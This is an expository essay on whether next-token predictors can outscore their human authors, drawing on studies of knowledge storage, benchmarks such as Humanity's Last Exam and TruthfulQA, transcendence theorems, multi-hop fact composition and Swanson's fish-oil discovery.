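*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training spread each task over several modules, but that adding a term to the training loss could send most of each task to its own module. Accuracy stayed about the same. A model can therefore cover many subjects without dividing the work by subject, though dividing it that way seems to do no harm.

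Facts also seem to be stored across all the modules. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's score on obscure facts depended more on its total number of parameters than on the number used for each token. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models with 32 modules per layer used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but stored nearly as much as ordinary models of the same total size. The comparison with a team of professionals therefore seems misleading, because each module seems to hold a bit of chemistry, a bit of law and some rules for commas, and the model answers every question using changing groups of modules.

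### Where the breadth runs out

Unlike an ideal predictor, real models have gaps in their knowledge, and these are largest on topics the corpus covers least. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in a model's parameters raised its accuracy on rare facts by about the same number of percentage points.

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge was founded or built. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's speciality and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. By 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had scored 83.4% overall, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.5%. On the most obscure tier, the leading models scored about 22–28%, probably including some lucky guesses, and the median model scored about 8%.

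Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them, and the last tier consists of questions that all six got wrong, so low scores there are partly a result of how Li built the test. The scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, because "I don't know" earns nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, well below the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals.

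Still, size alone won't close the gap soon. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters added almost 16 points to the overall score but only about 2 points on the last tier. Repetition also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text was also filler, the useful knowledge they stored fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages reduced that loss to a factor of 2, because the models learned to prioritize storing knowledge from the marked passages.

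This affects small specialities most. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify a computer scientist whose work had been cited 10 to 50 times, though someone who works in the same narrow area might well know that person's papers. The model would still cover far more fields than any one person, but in the obscure parts of many of them it would contain less knowledge than an ordinary specialist has.

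Languages with little written text should pose a similar problem. A model can reuse what it learned about the world from English, but a language's word for "heron" is as arbitrary as the year a museum opened.

The gaps close as models grow and more text appears on the web. For three years, Li and colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from 2023. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from multiple consecutive years.

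### Humanity's Last Exam

Expertise involves more than knowing obscure facts. Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in a January 2025 paper of the same name. Its 2,500 difficult academic questions, written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, often require reasoning as well as knowledge. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

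The early score was low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. But 74.2% on questions from so many specialists is far higher than one person could be expected to score, so it is good evidence that the model passes the single-person standard.

The total score is weaker evidence that the model is good at every subject. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 10% in computer science and AI, 9% in physics, 9% in the humanities and social sciences, 7% in chemistry and 4% in engineering, with the rest in other subjects. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 answered every mathematics question correctly, it must have got at least 56% of the others right. But a model could get the same total while failing every question in chemistry, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, which together make up only 20% of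 the exam. That is very unlikely, but only scores for each subject could rule it out.

The result also reflects more than text prediction. With tools, a model can look up what it doesn't remember and run programs to do calculations, whereas the models in the 2025 paper had no tools. Post-training has also taught it to work through long problems and check its steps, but post-training is much less able to make up for facts that a model never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised their scores on obscure facts by an average of 2.3 points, but the benefit disappeared on the most obscure tier.

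## Outscoring every author by drawing on the right one

Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and post-training to help it with Humanity's Last Exam, so we can't tell from its score whether prediction alone would let a model outscore everyone it learned from. Researchers have studied that question with theorems and small experiments.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved the results closest to the breadth argument. They consider *k* authors who answer questions, and a predictor trained on the answers. Each answer earns a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *R*(*f*) is the average score of *f* on a test, the predictor *f̂* transcends the authors *f*₁ to *fₖ* when

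*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*fᵢ*)

The predictor's average score has to be higher than the best author's. Everyone takes the same test, so specialists also have to answer questions outside their field.

### Why an exact predictor only matches the average

In the simplest case, every author is equally likely to answer every question, and the predictor has unlimited data and can learn any pattern. Minimizing log loss then makes it match the authors' mix of answers exactly. If seven of ten authors think the capital of Switzerland is Bern and three think it is Zurich, the predictor gives Bern a probability of 70%. If it samples answers from these probabilities, it gets this question right 70% of the time, which is also the authors' average.

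The same is true of every other question, so the predictor's score on the whole test is the average of the authors' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so under these conditions the exact predictor never beats the best author. This is Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*.

Adding more fields doesn't help. In the earlier example with fifty fields, every specialist averages 21.4. If all fifty write equally often about every field, the exact predictor also averages 21.4. It has learned what every specialist knows, but on any question it usually answers like one of the forty-nine specialists who don't know the question's field.

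To do better, either the predictor must stop picking answers at random, or the authors must write more about some subjects than others.

### Always giving the likeliest answer

A setting called temperature controls how closely a model's output follows its probabilities. At temperature 1, a token with a probability of 30% comes up 30% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always outputs the most likely one.

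In Proposition 4, Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can let a predictor outscore every author when each author specializes in a different field. They assume that each author is always right in their own field and guesses at random in the others. With ten such authors and four possible answers to each question, the right answer gets a probability of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/4, or 32.5%, and each wrong answer gets 22.5%. At temperature 1, the predictor scores 32.5%, the same as each author's average over the ten fields, but at temperature 0 it scores 100%. The test has to cover at least two of the fields, because on a test of only one, that field's specialist already scores 100%.

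The predictor doesn't need to know which author is the specialist. The nine guessers spread their answers evenly, so the specialist's one vote puts the right answer ahead. But if just two of the nine shared a misconception and the other seven guessed, their wrong answer would get 37.5% and the right one 27.5%, and the predictor would be wrong every time at temperature 0.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one model to predict the moves of chess players rated up to 1000 and another to predict those of players rated up to 1300. At low temperature, both models played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because the moves in its training games were less varied.

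### Writing more where one knows more

In practice, a cryptographer writes far more about ciphers than about leases. Zhang and colleagues noted that transcendence might be possible without lowering the temperature if each author's weight depended on the question. Abreu and colleagues worked out what this requires for two authors, *a* and *b*.

Let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the probability that *a* is the one writing, given the question *x*, and let *rₓ*(*a*) be the score that *a* can expect on that question. According to their Theorem 2.1, an exact predictor can beat both authors only if

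E[(*rₓ*(*a*) − *rₓ*(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

where E means the average over the questions in the test. The first bracket is how much better *a* does than *b* on the question, and the second is how much likelier *a* is to be its author. Their product is positive when whoever knows more about a question is also likelier to write about it. So the authors must, on the whole, write more where they know more.

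The proof starts from the predictor's score on question *x*, which is *g*(*a*|*x*)*rₓ*(*a*) + *g*(*b*|*x*)*rₓ*(*b*). Since the two weights sum to 1, this is higher than *a*'s score by *g*(*b*|*x*)(*rₓ*(*b*) − *rₓ*(*a*)). To beat *a*, the predictor needs the average of this difference to be positive. To beat *b*, it also needs the average of *g*(*a*|*x*)(*rₓ*(*a*) − *rₓ*(*b*)) to be positive. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition in the theorem.

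As an example, take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each of them averages 60%. If the expert writes 80% of the text in each field, the exact predictor is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. Other shares give other scores:

| Share of each field's text by its expert | Predictor's score | Each author's average |
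|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% | 60% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

At 50%, the two authors are equally likely to answer any given question, and the predictor only matches their average, as in Proposition 1. Below 50%, the authors write mostly about what they don't know, and the predictor does worse than either.

With a share of 80%, the predictor beats both the lawyer and the cryptographer overall by 18 points, but each is still 12 points better than it in their own field. Even at 100%, it only matches each of them in their own field. An exact predictor's score on any question is a weighted average of the authors' scores on that question, so it can't be higher than the best author's score. Skill selection can therefore meet the single-person standard but not the best-specialist standard. It also can't beat a team, since the lawyer and the cryptographer would score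 90% together by passing each question to the right person.

The condition in Theorem 2.1 is necessary for transcendence but doesn't guarantee it. The lawyer could study cryptography and become right 85% of the time there, while the cryptographer is right only 80% of the time and still knows little law. If each still writes 80% of the text in their original field, the condition holds comfortably, because the lawyer's large advantage in law outweighs the small mismatch in cryptography. But the predictor scores 79.5%, while the lawyer now averages 87.5%. A predictor has an advantage over each author when all of them are specialists, but one author who is good in several fields can remove it.

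### Imitating people who know their subject

Tom Cunningham had already argued less formally in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that a model can gain from specialization. A model that predicts the typical answer to each question will write about water as a hydrologist would and about insects as an entomologist would. It will also write about astrology as an astrologer would, since astrologers write most of the text on that subject. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

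Cunningham concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. In the essay's mathematical model, two people each learn the answers to different questions. A computer that reads what both have learned does better than either. But Cunningham conjectures that if both also write down their guesses about everything else, the computer will learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person studied.

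In some post-training, developers pay people to write good answers for a model to imitate. This usually improves the model's test scores, but most of these people aren't experts in the subjects they write about, so Cunningham suspects that the model may become worse at using an expert's niche knowledge.

The essay distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. A weakly superhuman model has a smaller error than people do on average. A medium one beats the average of people's answers. A strongly superhuman one beats the best single person over the whole set of questions, which is close to the single-person standard. A super-strong one does at least as well on each question as the person who is best at that question. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach every grade but the last by reducing noise and combining expertise.

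To reach the super-strong grade, a model would need something more, such as combining different people's knowledge, using knowledge they can't put into words, or starting from better assumptions about the world. Cunningham illustrates better assumptions with a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle, because the question's wording makes it predict what people believe. But if the user gives it the start of a record of where observers saw Venus that day, the best completion uses the cycle, because the model is now predicting what people will see.

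Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model doing this, and thought the evidence for superhuman imitation in general was unclear. Part of the difficulty is that many tests treat people's answers as correct by definition, so a model that was right where people were wrong would lose marks.

### Thousands of invented specialities

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model could already have been trained on. They took a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated authors then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, each linking two of these invented people, places or things. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the paragraphs and measured how often it completed such sentences correctly.

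The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each author knowledge of some of them. Every author knew 1% of all the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another. The researchers also varied a number α, which controlled how strictly the authors kept to the subjects they knew. An author with probability *s* of being right about facts in an area wrote down each fact there with probability α*s* + (1 − α). When α is 1, authors write nothing about areas they don't know at all. When it is 0.8, they write down 20% of the facts in those areas and get them all wrong.

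With enough authors, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, including when each author knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose steadily as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

Keeping to one's subject matters this much because non-experts far outnumber experts. If one author in 100 knows an area completely and the others don't know it at all, then when α is 0.8, the other 99 together write almost 20 times as much about it as the expert does. Even when α is 0.99, they write about as much as the expert. The expert's answer can still be the most likely one if the other 99 all make different mistakes, but if they all make the same mistake, the expert's answer has little chance of being the most likely unless they write almost nothing about the area.

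The test sentences contained no hint of who was writing, so the model couldn't recognise experts by their style. The experts' answers prevailed because of how often those answers appeared. A real corpus gives a model more clues about the author, since a page full of technical chemistry terms was usually written by a chemist. It is also much messier, because some authors write confidently about subjects they have never studied.

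### Averaging out mistakes

In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave the authors no specialities. Each of 100 authors knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, and all of them wrote about everything. At temperature 0, the model trained on their text got more than 80% of the facts right. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the authors' 20%.

The most likely answer is the one that the most authors give. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 authors give the right answer, while the other 80 are wrong in different ways. If those 80 choose at random among 50 wrong towns, only about one or two authors name each wrong town.

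Averaging across authors can work better than selecting the right one. No author in this experiment knew more than about a fifth of the facts in any field, so the model had no expert to draw on, yet it did about four times as well as the authors. Something similar could happen among real specialists. If lawyers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority of three lawyers is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of eleven 99.97%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would do better on these questions than the best lawyer, and so would meet the best-specialist standard.

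It still wouldn't meet the team standard, because eleven lawyers in a room can hold the same vote and also discuss the questions they disagree on. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn, about their own results, that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

Voting also depends on people being able to give the same answer. Eleven lawyers who each draft a contract will produce eleven different contracts, with no majority to follow. Voting is better suited to short answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

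A predictor can outscore an author even when trained on that author alone, if the author's mistakes are random slips. Proposition 3 in *Transcendence* concerns an expert who knows every answer but sometimes gives a random one instead. A predictor trained only on this expert's answers outscores the expert at low temperature, because the right answer to each question is still the most frequent. If the lawyer in the earlier example is wrong 10% of the time for this reason, the predictor can answer every legal question correctly at temperature 0. But if the lawyer has fixed false beliefs about 10% of the questions and writes most of the text on law, the predictor learns those beliefs and also scores 90% on law.

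### When many people make the same mistake

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov (2026), compares random errors with consistent ones. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would divide its probability equally between right and wrong solutions.

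When the training data contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution and the rest to all the wrong ones combined. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model was no more likely to produce the correct solution than a wrong one. When the models solved problems by choosing the most likely token at each step, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, while those trained on consistent errors got 35.5%.

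The models also followed the majority when a false rule was more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of cases, and at 80%, they did so in 90%. In most of these experiments, then, the models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent error. The one exception, which Krestnikov couldn't explain, was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. The lack of preference for the truth persisted in models with up to about 3 billion parameters, but Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Their training data covers the same facts in many more contexts, which may make a false rule easier to detect.

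Adding voters doesn't remove the errors they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if every member of a committee is more likely to be wrong than right on the same questions, the committee's error rate never falls below the share of those questions, however large the committee becomes. For example, if most lawyers have learned the same outdated rule on 5% of questions, a vote of ten thousand lawyers will be wrong on about 5%.

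Milder agreement makes extra voters less useful, but they still help. If *γ* is the correlation between the members' votes, *n* members are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten. Authors in a corpus learned from the same textbooks and often copy each other, so the corpus may contain far fewer independent sources than authors.

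For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, and tested language models on them. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Its largest version said that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest only explained what a mirror is.

The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had become better at predicting what people write. The test was deliberately hard on GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding those it consistently got right. The models answered at temperature 0, which makes them repeat popular misconceptions more often. If 54% of the relevant text contains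 the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a predictor will repeat it 54% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

Models have improved since then. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models come close to the human score on a newer version of the test, in which they choose between one true and one false answer. But the true answers differ from the false ones in style, such as how often they contain a negation. A simple program that used six such features, without seeing the questions, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. A high score on this version is therefore only limited evidence that a model has overcome people's misconceptions.

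Voting among language models can also fail when the models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Someone who always knew which model to believe could have reached that score, but counting votes doesn't show which model to believe.

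### Finding out whom to believe

Drawing on the right author can correct a shared misconception if the text makes clear that an expert is writing. A rheumatology textbook is unlikely to blame arthritis on knuckle cracking, so a model that has read the start of one should predict the correct answer, even if most people would get it wrong. A question on its own doesn't indicate that an expert will answer it. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3's truthfulness depended a good deal on the text before the question, and it did best after a prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

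A model that imitates a poor author may still have the knowledge to do better. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the chess moves of players at a given skill level. They chose positions in which it predicted a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a stronger one. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts in the model's internal activity. The classifiers did almost equally well whichever level of player the model was imitating, so its weaker play didn't come from having less chess knowledge available. If language models are similar, a wrong answer to a question asked without other context may mean only that the model is predicting someone who would get it wrong.

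Training can also estimate which authors are reliable without being given the correct answers. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sentences and comments that paid workers had labelled, for example as toxic or harmless. Their method treats every label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. Each worker's reliability score sets how much of the mixture is guessing. Training adjusts the model and the scores together to best fit the labels, so workers whose labels rarely fit the common pattern have less influence.

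On three sets of real labels from workers of very uneven quality, the method beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Ghiasvand and colleagues had picked the workers who agreed most and least often with the correct labels, so the differences between workers were unusually large. The method also requires knowing who wrote each label, and much of the text on the web is anonymous or copied. It can only detect workers who deviate from the pattern in the labels, so if nearly all workers shared a misconception, the few who knew better would look unreliable.

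## Combining knowledge that no single author had

A predictor can answer a question by drawing on the right author only if some author knows the answer. Some questions need one fact from a chemist and another from a lawyer, so neither could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues call combining different authors' knowledge to answer such a question "skill generalization". An exact predictor can't beat the best author on questions that the authors answer in the training text, but that limit doesn't apply to questions none of them answered.

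### Half a million pairs of fields

A thousand fields make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Someone who is an expert in three fields covers three of these pairs, so it would take at least 166,500 such people to cover them all, even if no two people covered the same pair. In practice, people who know more than one field usually know neighbouring ones, such as pharmacology and toxicology, so some pairs have thousands of experts and many probably have none.

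The number of pairs of fields also grows faster than the number of fields. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes how scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting any speciality that gets too large. Each speciality stays about the same size, but the number of specialities increases, and doubling that number roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser suggest that the growth in unnoticed connections may matter more than the growth of the literature itself.

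A model that has learned from all 1,000 fields has some knowledge of both fields in every pair. This gives it knowledge beyond what the separate fields contain only if some pairs have useful connections that nobody has noticed and the model can find them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago showed that such connections exist. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge" because every part of the argument is in print but nobody has put the parts together. His example came from medicine, although he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

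People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which cold makes the blood vessels in their fingers close up. The argument, which *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* also retells, has three steps:

1. Patients with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood, and their platelets clump together too easily.
2. Fish oil contains a fatty acid, EPA, that makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump.
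3. So fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

Different groups of researchers had published the two facts. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations linking the two sets. A Raynaud's specialist who followed every reference in the Raynaud's articles would not have come across the research on fish oil.

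Physicians at Albany Medical College soon tested the treatment. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah describe the trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to bring on an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, benefited. Of these patients who had an attack in the first test, five of the 11 who took fish oil later stopped having attacks in the tests, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

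Swanson presented the trial as support for his method in a short letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). But the physicians said they tried fish oil because its fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may have had the idea independently. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that one can never know whether somebody has already thought of a connection, and claim only that nobody had published it.

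By 1996, they had described seven cases. In one, 11 indirect links suggested that magnesium deficiency might play a part in migraine, and more than 12 research groups later reported either such a deficiency or some benefit from magnesium supplements. In another, a connection that nobody had mentioned suggested that indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect people against Alzheimer's disease, could make patients' thinking worse. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists other forms that such knowledge can take, including a published refutation unknown to people who still believe the hypothesis.

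Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote software to help with the search. It takes the titles of articles on two topics and lists the words they share, leaving out about 5,000 common ones. The user then has to decide which shared words point to a real connection, and Swanson and Smalheiser found that this takes a high level of expertise in the subject. A language model could in principle bring such expertise to every pair of fields, which no single user could do.

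### What prediction rewards

Before Swanson's article, no one had published the idea that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. Drawing that conclusion would not have lowered the loss of a model trained on everything published up to then, because the conclusion never appeared in the text it had to predict. Predicting it would even have raised the loss slightly. If the model gave "fish oil" a probability of 2% after the words "Treatments for Raynaud's include", only 98% would be left for the treatments that authors actually named, which would add about 0.03 bits to the loss each time.

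But training does reward a model for joining facts when authors have joined them. Suppose an article about a film mentions the year its director was born. A model can predict the year if it knows who directed the film and when that person was born. Many such cases might teach it a general way of joining facts, which it could then apply to facts that nobody has joined. Or it might just memorise the director's year of birth as another fact about the film.

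Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model with a bias towards simple solutions could learn the general method once there are too many combinations to memorise. Combinations accumulate quickly in the artificial world that Zhang and Chen (2026) use in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, which has 1,000 entities with ten facts about each. That makes 10,000 single facts but 100,000 chains of two facts. A model that learns a rule for joining facts can work out the chains from the 10,000 single facts instead of storing another 100,000 answers.

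### Questions that need two specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested this with the fictional facts and simulated authors from their earlier experiments. Each author now knew just one of the 5,000 areas and never wrote anything false. Answering each test question required two facts from different areas. For example, one author might know who invented a machine, and another might know where that inventor was born, but no author could say where the inventor of the machine was born.

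The training text also included up to 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same area, but none that joined facts from different areas. These sentences gave the model, a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, examples of what a joined fact looks like. After training, it recalled the single facts almost perfectly. With all 80,000 joined sentences, it answered 34% of the test questions correctly. The researchers' baseline was 20%, a score achievable without joining any facts by using simple statistics such as which town appears most often as a birthplace.

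Accuracy rose steadily as training included more sentences that joined facts. However, a real specialist knows only a limited number of facts to join, so such sentences would eventually run out. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while varying the joined sentences made no difference.

The largest improvement came from letting the model write out the intermediate step, which raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues remark that this turns skill generalization into skill selection. The model first writes down the inventor's name, which one author knows, and then gives that person's birthplace, which another author knows, so each step requires only what a single author knows.

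Two specialists could do the same by exchanging notes. In this experiment, they would have answered every question correctly, because each author's facts were all true. The model answered some questions that no single author could, but it did much worse than the authors could have done together.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues had already noticed this difficulty in language models in a 2023 paper, where they named it the "compositionality gap". They measured how often a model gets a combined question wrong even though it can answer both of its parts. According to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

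The design of a transformer helps explain why it is hard for a model to combine two facts without writing anything down. The model has to look up the first fact and use it to look up the second, all in one pass through its layers. The second lookup happens in later layers, which can't retrieve facts stored in earlier ones, so the model needs another copy of the second fact in the later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes evidence of a related failure, in which a model finds the first fact correctly but its later layers often don't use it.

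Karmim and colleagues studied what kind of training text would close the gap. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. The models could answer 97% of questions about single facts but almost none of the form "When was X's friend born?" The researchers then added sentences that joined two facts, but only about some of the people. With the best mixture of sentences, the models answered 76% of new two-fact questions about those people. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with all nine mixtures.

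The added sentences that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend helped the models answer in one step, but those that named the friend first did not. A textbook that spells out every step may therefore teach a model little about combining facts without writing out its reasoning.

These results suggest that models would have trouble combining the rarest pairs of fields. If nobody knows both fields, nobody writes the sentences that join them, and the models needed sentences like these. But Karmim and colleagues note that real documents often mention related facts close together, and that this might also teach a model to combine them. They couldn't test this with their invented biographies.

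Zhang and Chen found that training a model to predict every token can make it worse at combining facts. Standard small transformers correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities that had never been the middle link in a sentence joining two facts. Zhang and Chen then designed models that run through the same layers twice and pass the middle link to the second run as if it were a word in the text. When they trained the models to predict only the answers, two of the three versions got nearly every question right. When they trained the best version on every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose to 78% on average and then declined, although it could still recall both facts needed for each answer.

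### Joining well-known facts

Large models are better at combining facts they learned from ordinary text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. One possible reason is that a real fact appears in many contexts in the corpus, including some where people have combined it with other facts.

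In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that require combining real facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but give only the final answer.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
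| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored close to chance. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from a version of the test in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers contained no useful information but gave the models more computation before the answer, and they raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two facts from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning directly, so he counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

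Models combine facts much more reliably when the prompt states them than when they must be recalled from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, with reasoning switched off, on questions such as when the director of *Jaws* was born. The questions used only facts that the model had recalled correctly one at a time. From memory, the models combined two facts 37–64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, they combined two every time, even with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains of facts mixed in.

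Even joining facts in a prompt seems to take a lot of training. A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series by Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with very short problems. Each problem gives three people's birth years and pairs each of them with another person born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people. Only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did noticeably better than the 33% expected from guessing. They reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

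Most leading models now write out their reasoning, so they can avoid much of this difficulty. If someone asks what could help patients whose blood is too thick, a model can list things that make blood thinner, and fish oil may be among them. But writing out the steps helps only once someone has thought of the question. The test questions all specify which facts to join, whereas Swanson had to notice that research on fish oil was relevant to Raynaud's.

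### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models, which contain so much knowledge from so many fields, hadn't connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Patel argued that a person who had memorised even a small part of that knowledge would surely have noticed something new.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern considers this a real puzzle and offers several answers. One is that a model's weights are frozen after training, so it can't learn from what it has just worked out. Gwern compares the model to a person who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea.

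Another answer is that models think only when someone gives them a task. People's minds wander, and they may have an idea in the shower about something they haven't considered for years. Gwern suggests that the brain may keep picking two memories at random, looking for a link between them and bringing the rare interesting result to our attention. A developer could copy this by having one model look for links between random pairs of ideas while another judges the results, and then storing the good ones. Each new idea could be combined with all the old ones, so the supply wouldn't soon run out.

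Gwern's remaining explanation is cost. Almost all pairs of concepts yield nothing useful, and the most valuable pairs may seem the least related, which makes it hard to narrow the search. Gwern guesses that daydreaming could make a model as much as 20 times more expensive to run, and few customers would pay that for an occasional insight.

Some invented numbers show the scale of the problem. If each of 1,000 fields has 1,000 important ideas, there are a million ideas and about 500 billion pairs. Considering every pair once, at one cent each, would cost $5 billion. If one pair in a million contains a useful connection, there are 500,000 useful pairs. If the judge recognises all of them but also wrongly approves one useless pair in a thousand, it will approve about 500 million useless pairs, or 1,000 for every useful one.

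Whether that matters depends on how easily people can test the results. A doctor would need something like the 17-week Albany trial to test each suggested treatment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says Swanson's kind of discovery particularly suits machines because it involves more literature than anyone can read. But it warns that most possible paths between concepts are scientifically meaningless and that only experiments can show which suggestions are right. In mathematics, a computer can check a complete formal proof, so a model can make a huge number of bad attempts without wasting anyone's time.

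The two-fact experiments suggest a further answer to Patel's question, which is that training on text gives a model little practice at making connections that nobody has made. Models may also have made a few discoveries that people overlooked. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one participant mentions a report that a model solved a step in making a chemical and plausibly explained why it worked, although nobody could find the solution online.

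### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI makes discoveries of this sort, at least in mathematics. Patel calls this "search-and-match discovery" and credits it with hundreds of important results, including OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

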